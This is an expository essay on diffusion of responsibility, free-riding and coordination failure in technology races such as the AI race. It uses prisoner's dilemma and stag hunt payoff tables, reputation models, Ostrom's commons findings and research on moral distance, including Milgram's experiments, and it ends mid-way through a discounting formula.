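# Diffusion of responsibility and coordination failure in technology races

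## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible as the number of people who could act or have contributed grows. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly among people who witness an emergency together. Coordination failure, a term from economics, occurs when a group settles on an outcome that every member likes less than another they could reach together. Both ideas come up in discussions of technology races, where firms or states gain by developing a technology before their rivals. Competitors may take risks with other people's safety that most of them would not take if they had no rivals.

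Suppose an engineer works at one of four firms racing to be the first to sell an AI system that can run a laboratory unattended. She thinks there is perhaps a 2% chance that the product will help cause a disaster, years after its release, among people who have never heard of the firm. She would not pour solvent into the stream behind her house to save the disposal fee, and her neighbours would soon punish her if she did. This is a simple example of moral restraint, which means forgoing an act that would benefit oneself because it harms others. On one common account, moral restraint evolved in small groups whose members could watch each other.

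At work her situation differs in several ways. The possible victims are strangers, some not yet born, and years and many other people's decisions separate her code from their injury. This kind of separation, in space, time or causal steps, is called moral distance. Six hundred colleagues have also worked on the product, and a safety team is assigned to worry about it, so her share of the responsibility feels small. If she resigned, the firm would fill her post within a month. Her managers can reason the same way about the whole firm, since the other three firms would sell much the same product to the same customers. This is the replacement argument, the claim that refraining changes nothing because someone else will do the same thing. Withdrawing would also cost the firm money, and customers who leave for a rival may not come back.

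The argument starts with local restraint and moves through distance, shared responsibility and replaceability to competition. Some of these steps are claims about what people feel and others are claims about which actions are worthwhile, so one can be true even if another is false. The engineer might care a great deal about distant strangers and still be right that her resignation would do nothing for them.

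People in roughly her position have described it in public. Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) reproduced the resignation statement of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing AI developers. He wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This claim is stronger than the replacement argument because it implies that holding back would make matters worse. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI firms had signed a statement on slowing development, as Fortune (2026)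 reported. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reprinted a passage in which the signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Because these people chose to speak, their statements are good evidence that insiders reason this way but weak evidence of how many do, and they don't establish whether the reasoning is correct.

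### Feelings, incentives and outcomes

Suppose all four firms neglect a line of safety research whose results they would share. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Each engineer assumes that the work is someone else's job and feels little unease about leaving it. This psychological change needs no selfish motive. It can occur even when acting would require almost no effort or sacrifice, as in the bystander experiments, where people were less likely to help when they thought others had also heard the emergency.

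Free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit such as safety while leaving its cost to others, could produce the same neglect among people with no such feelings. Suppose each of four firms can spend 4 on the research, and each firm's results are worth 2 to every firm, itself included. If all four do the research, each receives 8 and spends 4, for a gain of 4. If none does, each gains nothing. But a firm always gets back only 2 of the 4 it spends on its own research, and a firm that leaves the work to the other three receives 6 without spending anything. Four computer programs written to maximise profit would therefore neglect the research just as four firms would.

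The shared results are a public good, which Economics Online's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as a good that nobody can restrict to those who paid for it and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, gives the example of a city subway, which everyone wants but each resident would rather let others fund. He also calls AI itself a public good, which seems wrong because a firm can easily refuse its service to people who do not pay. The lower risk that results when firms are careful fits the definition much better. This correction doesn't affect Juvshik's main point, which is that a company that pauses gives its rivals a share of the added safety and a chance to get ahead.

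People can also provide a public good by refraining from something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people pool resources from cases in which they limit their own conduct, as when factories cut pollution. Holding back in a technology race is a case of the second kind. The entry also notes an odd consequence of the definition: if nobody contributes, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because there is no benefit for anyone to enjoy.

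Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility are easy to confuse because both tend to get worse as groups grow. Free-riding is a problem of incentives, which David Hume described in the eighteenth century in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each sees that the project will end if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In modern terms, each of the two neighbours is pivotal, meaning that his choice decides whether the outcome occurs, while hardly anyone in the larger group is. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the incentive. If somebody pays the firms the full cost of the research and they start at once, free-riding was probably the cause. If the work still goes undone, the explanation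 more likely lies in what people feel or believe.

Coordination failure describes a group's outcome and implies nothing about how its members feel. Even conscientious people who don't want to free-ride can fail to coordinate if each expects the others to do the wrong thing. Basic game theory explains how this happens.

### Two firms that may hold back or race

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no party would gain by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

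Here are two firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried out a game with this structure in 1950, on two colleagues who played it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners tempted to confess.

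Trusting B gives A no reason to hold back. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Racing is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p* and grows as A becomes more confident that B will hold back.

In a stag hunt, each firm prefers to hold back if and only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

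| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm A races** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag together or go off separately after hares. If B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back too and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both firms prefer mutual restraint. If they both end up racing, the result is a coordination failure in the strict sense.

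A's best choice depends on *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*, so A should hold back when *p* is above 4/7, about 57 percent. If A has no idea what its rival will do and treats both choices as equally likely, it expects 5 from holding back and 5.5 from racing, so it races. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" in such a case. Two firms can therefore both race out of ordinary caution, even though each would prefer that both hold back.

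Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the same comparison for two AI companies. They distinguish a company's trust in its rival from the four payoffs that determine how much trust it needs. In the stag hunt, if holding back alone had a payoff of 2 instead of 0, perhaps because customers rewarded the careful firm, the required confidence would fall from 57 to 40 percent. They add that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

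The difference is clearest when one firm moves first and the other can see its choice. In the stag hunt, if A holds back, B does too, because it gets 10 by holding back and only 7 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, B sees A hold back and races to get 5. A can foresee this, so it races from the start. Inspection, openness and early gestures of good faith can therefore be enough to prevent a race in the stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma they fail unless something also changes the payoffs.

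A common rule could change them by setting a limit that binds every competitor at once, with a penalty for breaking it. In the first table, any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty of 2.5, racing yields 2.5 against a restrained rival and −1.5 against a racing one, and holding back is better in both cases. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm would hold back if its rival raced but would still race if its rival held back. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without a regulator, because the prospect of retaliation makes betrayal less attractive. Askell and colleagues note that the repeated prisoner's dilemma may then come to resemble a stag hunt.

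### Conscience as a payoff

Because payoffs count everything that a party cares about, the tables can also include moral restraint, as guilt that lowers the payoff from racing for the people who run a firm. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured conscience on this scale. If guilt lowers the managers' payoff from racing in the prisoner's dilemma by 2.5, whatever the rival does, it has the same effect as the penalty of 2.5, and both firms hold back with no rule in force. But if the victims are far away and the work is divided among six hundred people, so that the guilt shrinks to 0.5, racing yields 4.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one. The firms are then back in the prisoner's dilemma, although neither the market nor the technology has changed.

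Managers who accept the replacement argument instead feel the full 2.5 if their firm alone races, and nothing if the rival would have done the same harm anyway. The payoff is then 2.5 for racing alone and 1 for racing together, while the payoffs for holding back stay at 3 and 0. This is a stag hunt, and such managers will hold back only if they think the chance that their rival does so is better than two in three. As Coxon describes them, his former colleagues seem more like these managers than like people who have stopped caring.

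Diffusion of responsibility can therefore add to the effect of bad incentives. A firm that feels less responsible is less reluctant to race, so it may need an outside penalty to hold it back where it once would have needed none.

### Which table fits a real race

Journalists usually use the first table. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the position of the AI firms a classic prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that any firm or country that slows alone risks defeat. But holding back alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so the fear of slowing alone doesn't show which one applies. That depends on what a firm would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still race, and in a stag hunt if it would gladly hold back as well. The employees' statement doesn't show which game the firms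 are in either, since firms in both would have reason to welcome a common rule.

Whether firms race may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compare racing, which means developing at full speed, with pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work can keep up. In their two-firm model, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are equilibria when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high.

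Some races fit neither table. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely in a round get 2 each, and two who both act safely get 1 each, so in any single round both do better by racing. Racing becomes a dilemma only over the whole game, where two players who are always safe can expect 59 each and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Racing leaves both worse off once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, but below that neither has a self-interested reason to stop.

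Using these terms loosely hides the differences. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the AI race as a coordination failure, but also holds that each actor does better by accelerating, whatever the others do. On that description, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. The label matters because a reader who sees "coordination failure" may conclude that better communication would be enough.

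None of these games includes the people the engineer was worried about. An externality is an effect of a decision on people who have no part in making it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. The hazard externality of a technology race is the part of the added risk of catastrophe that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of its calculation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, the firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Competition can also hurt the competitors and benefit outsiders. Companies can be trapped in a price war that benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law protects that kind of competition.

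Harm to later generations is the hardest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free-riding illustrates this with climate change. Nations that last for centuries face a free-rider problem because they may all end up worse off if they fail to limit emissions. The rich and old people alive today mostly don't face that problem, because the harm falls on those who come after them and they would not be better off even if they all showed restraint. If the dangers of a technology race arrive late enough, the people who run the firms could be in the same position. They would have no shared interest in stopping, so neither more trust among them nor an agreement that served only their own interests would protect later generations.

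## How small communities restrain their members

An engineer has several reasons not to pour solvent into the stream behind her house. She will deal with her neighbours for years. They talk to one another, they can make her life unpleasant, and she probably likes some of them. Game theorists have worked out how much repeated dealings and gossip can restrain people. The effect of both depends on conditions that are common in a village and much rarer in a global industry.

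### Repeated dealings

Suppose two parties repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where cooperating means holding back from a harm. The usual labels for the payoffs are T for cheating a partner who cooperates (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual cheating (1) and S for cooperating with a cheat (0). A payoff in the next round is worth less than the same payoff now, because people are impatient and the relationship may end before they collect it. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures both effects. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes one round from now, δ² if two rounds from now, and so on.

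Now let both players use a trigger strategy. As Nowak and Sigmund explain in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), someone with this strategy cooperates until the other player cheats and then cheats in every round that follows. Cheating may take time to come to light, as when a poison needs months to kill the fish downstream, so let L be the number of rounds before the victim notices. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns T for L rounds and P in every later round, which is worth [T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ]/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

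R ≥ T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ, which rearranges to δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.50 if the victim notices after one round and at least about 0.87 if the victim notices after five. If δ reflects only the chance that the relationship survives another round, these thresholds correspond to relationships that last, on average, two rounds and nearly eight rounds. Neighbours who expect to stay for decades easily meet both requirements, but a contractor passing through may meet neither.

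Delay can therefore undo restraint even among patient people. If δ is 0.9, cooperation survives a lag of six rounds but not seven. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) has a similar result for news that spreads slowly. In its model, two agents play at many locations, and warnings about cheating travel through a network. The cheat collects the highest payoff until the warning arrives, so cooperation gets harder as the longest route grows. Late penalties also weaken cooperation, even when detection is immediate. In a simulation from *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022), more defectors survived when fines arrived five time steps after the offence than when they arrived at once.

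Players who see each other's moves late can still sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before responding, according to a proof by Fudenberg and others cited in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026). The proof shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and real players may not find it.

### Reputation and gossip

Direct retaliation works only between people who meet often and have good memories. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that memory limits and misread behaviour make it impractical in well-connected groups of even moderate size. Gossip helps because it lets people respond to what someone did to others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which I help you and somebody else helps me.

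Nowak and Sigmund derived a condition for it in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. Someone who refuses to help saves c but earns a bad name. The next person who could help him will turn him down only if she has heard about the refusal, and the probability of that is q. Refusing therefore costs him about qb in lost help, so helping pays if qb is greater than c, or

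q > c/b.

The same rule applies to restraint, where c is the gain a person gives up and b is the harm others are spared. It resembles Hamilton's rule for altruism among relatives, in which genetic relatedness must exceed c/b, but Nowak and Sigmund's version uses acquaintance instead of kinship.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that reputation encourages generosity. Players receive money and can give some of it to another player who will never be able to repay them. In the studies that Nowak and Sigmund review, people gave more when they knew more about the recipient's past, and many gave more than twice as often when they knew that others would hear of it. Some players gave even when they knew nobody would find out, which reputation can't explain, so some of the restraint in a small community probably has other causes.

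Gossip also has to include the right details. A villager who refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat himself to anyone who hears only about the refusal. Nowak and Sigmund describe an analysis by Ohtsuki and Iwasa of 4,096 strategies for indirect reciprocity, of which only eight were stable. All eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Real players who rightly refused to help a defector tended to give more in the next round, as if to repair their reputation, which suggests they didn't trust one another to make this distinction.

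*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about strangers who meet at random. They can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if they can see how a partner treated people who cooperated. If they can see only whether the partner's past encounters involved conflict, they can sustain it only when the temptation to cheat is small, meaning that 2(T − R) is less than R − S in the notation used here. Payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and S = 0 fail this test, since 4 is more than 3.

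### Punishment and sympathy

Communities also punish offenders directly. In one experiment that Nowak and Sigmund describe, two people played a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and an observer could then pay to reduce their earnings. Observers often paid to punish defectors who had not harmed them. But punishment is itself a public good, so everyone would rather let a neighbour confront someone who is polluting the stream. Punishment may also waste more than it saves. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) found in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* that it is efficient only under a small range of conditions.

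Withholding help is a penalty that is easier to impose. In ordinary public-goods experiments, people contribute a good deal at first and less in later rounds. Contributions held up when the experimenters alternated these rounds with rounds of the helping game, because players gave more to those who had contributed. Similarly, a family may keep from polluting a village stream, even without the threat of a fine, if its neighbors would refuse to lend it a tractor.

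Sympathy can restrain people even when the victim can't retaliate or complain. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* that people tend to care about others in proportion to how much they see them and cooperate with them for mutual benefit. On this view, village life produces sympathy as well as fear of retaliation, but people feel little sympathy for strangers, whom retaliation and gossip also protect least.

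### Size, anonymity and outsiders

As a community grows, two members who have met once are less likely to meet again, which lowers δ. Members are also less likely to know each other's reputations, which lowers q. Suppose each person can keep track of about 100 others. In a village of 150, the chance of knowing a given person's reputation is about two in three, so indirect reciprocity works if an act of help is worth more than 1.5 times its cost. In a town of 10,000, the chance is about one in a hundred, so the help must be worth more than 100 times its cost. Under full anonymity, q is zero and no benefit is large enough. Anonymity also defeats the trigger strategy, because the victim doesn't know whom to stop cooperating with. Delay can also lower q if the offender moves away before anyone discovers what he did.

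Institutions that keep reliable public records can restore some of the restraint that reputation loses as groups grow. On eBay, buyers and sellers who will never meet again rate each other, and everyone can see the totals. Nowak and Sigmund call this a very crude form of assessment but say it seems to be enough.

The leading firms in a technology race may also be better placed than townspeople to keep promises to each other. There are few of them, they watch one another closely and they expect to compete for years, so δ and q could both be high. But outsiders have nothing to withhold from the firms as punishment. Similarly, a village where gossip keeps neighbors honest with each other can still dump its waste on the next village downstream.

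### What lasting commons had in place

Many communities use rules as well as gossip to restrain their members. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Each member can gain by taking too much, and many scholars had assumed that only private ownership or the state could prevent ruin. Ostrom described groups that had governed themselves for centuries, along with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. The limit was easy to check, and a local official had good reason to check it, since he fined violators and kept half of each fine.

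The systems that lasted tended to share eight features. They had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suited local conditions, and a say for most users in changing those rules. They had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside governments respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems were organised as smaller units nested within larger ones. Ostrom did not claim to have proved that all eight were necessary.

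A global technology industry lacks several of the conditions that help small communities restrain their members. Nobody can decide worldwide who may develop a technology, so a newcomer can ignore what existing firms have agreed. The people who would suffer most from an accident usually have no say in the rules. Rivals can't count hidden research the way villagers can count the cows on a shared meadow. Small penalties for a first offense make sense when the meadow will recover from a bad season, but they are poorly suited to a technology whose first serious accident could be irreversible. National governments can provide courts and inspectors at home, but no comparable body has authority over the governments themselves.

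The number of participants is probably not the main obstacle to similar restraint in a technology race. Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, and a race may have only a handful of leading firms. A bigger difference is that a race can harm people outside it (the hazard externality), whereas Törbel's herders lived off the pasture they could have ruined, and so would their children. Ostrom's findings give good reason to think that competitors can protect something they all depend on, but less reason to think that they will protect outsiders.

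### A moral psychology for small societies

Persson and Savulescu think the problem comes from human moral psychology, not only from missing institutions. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) argues that for almost all of human history, people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu think human moral psychology suits those conditions and is a poor guide to technologies that can affect the whole planet, which they already thought included artificial intelligence.

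The dispositions that Persson and Savulescu consider "hard-wired", meaning genetically based and present under normal social conditions, are these:

- People care most about family and friends, less about acquaintances and very little about strangers.
- They respond more to an individual in front of them than to statistical victims, and their sympathy doesn't grow in step with the number who suffer.
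- They care more about the near future than the distant future, even in their own lives.
- They return favours and want to punish those who cheat, a pattern known as tit-for-tat.
- They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they merely allow.
- They believe that people have a right to what they make or are the first to claim.

Some of these dispositions would make the engineer less careful about strangers who might die years from now, and experiments have measured several such effects of distance. But others support restraint. Tit-for-tat makes the threat behind a trigger strategy believable. People also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, which should make her more reluctant to write dangerous code, at least while she can see the connection between the code and the harm. Persson and Savulescu object to this disposition mainly because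 it lets rich countries ignore global poverty. Their objection applies less directly to a firm that releases a hazardous product, because the firm is acting rather than failing to act.

Persson and Savulescu's argument also depends on the claim that causing harm is easier than providing a benefit of the same size. The World Health Organization needed ten years to eradicate smallpox, but they think someone who released the virus at major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. If they are right, a world with powerful enough technology might not survive even one cheat, though a village can usually survive an occasional one.

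Persson and Savulescu recommend research into biomedical moral enhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes to improve people's moral motivation, alongside education and better institutions. The philosopher John Harris objected that this would threaten freedom by making immoral acts impossible. Persson and Savulescu answered that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as people who are already virtuous, who are no less free than others. Even if their answer succeeds, no existing treatment makes people's concern for near and distant others more equal, and effective methods may come too late, as they admit.

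### Has moral concern outgrown its origins?

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that morality evolved in small competing groups but deny that this fixes its limits. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) summarises their evidence, which includes the abolition of slavery and the rise of human rights and animal rights. If people could care only about their own group, none of these should have happened. Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect signs of predators when young. On their view, people's moral concern can widen when they are safe from war, disease and scarcity, and institutions can provide that safety.

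Persson and Savulescu reply that the theory covers too few of the dispositions on their list. Threat doesn't explain why people neglect their own distant future, and favouritism towards relatives is common even among people who are rich and safe. They also distinguish what societies declare from what they do. European Union law recognises animals as sentient, yet farms in the EU breed and kill billions of them. Few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. If better institutions are the answer, voters must first care enough to elect politicians who will create them.

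However, institutions can sometimes improve behaviour without improving people's motives. Sauer and colleagues give the example of markets, in which selfish people cooperate with strangers around the world. They also cite Buchanan and Powell's view that murder declined in Europe largely because states became better at keeping the peace, while people's wish to kill one another may not have changed. These examples weaken the case that moral psychology must improve before behaviour can. The difficulty about voters remains, because somebody still has to want the institution.

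If a sense of threat from outsiders narrows moral concern, as Buchanan and Powell's theory holds, a technology race between hostile states could narrow it when the stakes are highest. The evidence for that mechanism is disputed. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, point to cross-cultural research that casts doubt on competition and disease as triggers of this narrowing.

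They have a more basic complaint that both sides' appeal to human origins is "sometimes undertheorized". The economist Friedrich Hayek, for example, dismissed the desire for a just distribution of wealth as a primitive instinct that endangered free markets. A socialist could dismiss greed in the same way. Human behaviour is so flexible that theorists can usually attribute whatever they dislike today to an ancient instinct. The history is also uncertain. Some present-day foragers belong to networks ten times larger than the 150 people that researchers often assume, and archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread war between groups in the period when these dispositions supposedly evolved.

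Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio are right that Persson and Savulescu could drop the evolutionary story and keep most of their argument. Persson and Savulescu identify the dispositions from how people now respond to climate change and poverty. The evolutionary story mainly supports the further claim that these dispositions are hard to change, and only weakly, because a trait's age doesn't determine how hard it is to change. Customs can last for centuries, and people can learn to control old impulses. Experiments can test whether people today care less about distant victims, and by how much, without any theory of how our ancestors lived.

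## Why distance in space and time weakens restraint

An engineer who poured solvent into a local stream would see the dead fish and hear from her neighbours, but she may never learn whom her code has hurt. Researchers who study the effect of such distance mostly ask people to judge someone else's wrongdoing, because that is easier to arrange than giving them a chance to do harm themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of how others would judge the engineer than of what she would do.

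### Judging distant wrongs

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven short stories to 237 adults. The participants came from five small-scale societies (the Tsimane’ and the Shuar in South America, the people of Yasawa in Fiji, the Karo Batak in Indonesia and the Sursurunga in Melanesia), a Ukrainian village and Californian cities. In each story, a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheats a stranger at market, spreads a false rumour about a rival, bribes a witness so that an innocent man takes the punishment, or rapes a woman he doesn't know.

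Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again under three assumptions, always in the same order: that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. The authority's approval had a clear effect in only four. Distance softened judgements most in the Ukrainian village and least on Yasawa, with the Californians in between. People generally still thought the distant acts were wrong.

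Fessler and colleagues explain this pattern by what people gain from condemning others. Condemning someone takes time and makes enemies, and it mainly benefits people among those they deal with, who may then behave better or think more highly of them. The explanation fits Persson and Savulescu's view that human morality suits small communities, though the results would be the same if people had learned the habit from their culture.

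The design may exaggerate the effect. Each participant answered nearly the same question four times, which could have suggested to them that the new circumstances ought to matter. Fessler and colleagues also analysed only the acts that the participant had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad". These were about 95 percent of the acts, but someone who starts at the bottom of a scale can only move up, so careless answers would look like leniency. Participants might also have reported what people in the other place or time would think. Fessler and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that people often idealise the past, so participants might have been expected to imagine stricter ancestors.

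A bigger limitation is that no participant had to decide whether to hurt anyone. Someone can care little about a theft in a distant country and still refuse to steal there. The theory about the costs and benefits of condemnation doesn't predict how guilty people will feel about their own acts. The stories also put distant wrongs in the past, where nobody can prevent them, whereas a technology race threatens people in the future. The study does support the narrower claim that the engineer can expect less blame from her neighbours for a harm overseas than for one in their stream. If fear of blame helps restrain her, she has less reason for restraint even if her sympathy doesn't fade.

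### A theory that predicts the opposite

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there. Moral principles are abstract and excuses are usually details, so the theory implies that people should judge distant wrongs more harshly. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported this result in 2008. Participants read stories about acts such as a brother and sister having sex once, using birth control, and condemned the acts more severely when they imagined them happening next year instead of tomorrow.

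Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found that people made more extreme moral judgements when they were thinking concretely. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated experiments from both sides with Serbian students. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), 116 students gave an average of −2.44 to acts set on the next day and −2.32 to acts set a year later, a difference that chance could easily produce. They still found no effect of time when they added the Israeli and American data, for a total of 210 people.

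The other results are mixed. Students judged acts more harshly from another person's viewpoint than from their own, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, students who had just listed ways to stay healthy, which should make them think concretely, judged acts more harshly than students who had listed reasons to stay healthy.

The theory's first step, that distance makes people think more abstractly, is also in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants, who chose whether to describe actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. Distance in time shifted these choices by 0.08 standard deviations and distance in space by 0.04, compared with 0.92 and 0.55 in the original experiments.

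*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, blames inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Even if the defenders are right about abstraction, they still need to explain the mixed results on moral judgement. The theory gives little reason to expect distance to make people more careful. The theory's problems don't confirm Fessler and colleagues' account either, because distance could have no consistent effect on judgements about the future.

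### Harming a victim nearby

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closer to the question of what people will do. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor who received no shocks. Milgram varied how close the victim was, with 40 participants in each version, and recorded how many went all the way to 450 volts. He gives these figures in *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

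| Position of the victim | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, with protests that the participant could hear | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

Most of the fall in obedience in Milgram's experiments came when the victim was in the same room as the participant. Hearing his protests through the wall made almost no difference. But moving him closer changed more than the distance. A participant in the same room could see the victim suffer, and the victim could see who was hurting him. Holding the victim's hand on the shock plate also required physical force, which people may dislike using at any distance. Milgram discussed several of these explanations but could not separate them.

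Later critics have questioned whether the experiments measured obedience at all. Gina Perry went through the recordings and papers in the Yale archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013). She found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press reluctant participants, and that many participants later said they had doubted the shocks were real. In 2020 she and several colleagues reanalyzed Milgram's data and found that people who believed the victim was in pain were more likely to disobey. A participant who can't see the victim may find it easier to suspect a trick, so disbelief could explain some of the apparent effect of distance.

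Nobody has repeated the whole series, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger came closest in 2009 by stopping at 150 volts, the point where the victim first demands to be let out. He found that 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, against 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version, but he didn't vary the victim's position. The obedience results have more support from later work than the proximity results, which still depend on four groups of 40 people from sixty years ago. The proximity results make it plausible that people do more harm when they can't see the victim, at least when someone in authority is telling them to go on. A chain of command can create a similar separation between people in the same building.

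### Distance without its usual companions

The victim's visibility is one of several things that usually change with distance. A person on the other side of the world is also more likely to belong to another nation, harder to get information about, and harder to help. Nagel and Waldmann tried to separate these factors in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). In five experiments, they asked how strongly a person was obliged to help a stranger in need, and varied the distance while controlling for group membership, the directness of the information and the ability to help. Distance alone made no difference. They also used Bayesian statistics, which can support the absence of an effect, whereas a standard significance test can only fail to find one.

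Nagel and Waldmann's result suggests another reading of the seven-society study by Fessler and colleagues, where the distant wrongs took place "in another society". Participants may have been more lenient because the people involved were outsiders, and a distant wrong among their own people might have seemed as bad as a nearby one. The two studies don't directly conflict, however, because Nagel and Waldmann asked about helping, while Fessler and colleagues asked about wrongdoing.

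If distance weakens concern through the factors that usually accompany it, changing those factors could restore concern without bringing anyone closer. The engineer might become more careful if she met people hurt by an earlier product, or if an investigator could trace an injury back to her team. But victims who are not yet born lack almost every feature that usually makes a nearby stranger matter. She can't meet them, they belong to no group she knows, and she can't be sure that anything she does now will help them.

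### Discounting and delayed rewards

A person who cares about a future harm may still give it less weight because it is late. The discount factor δ from the repeated prisoner's dilemma does this for a player's own payoffs, and the same arithmetic applies to losses that fall on others. At a discount rate of *r* a year, a loss of *X* in *t* years counts today as

*X*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*.

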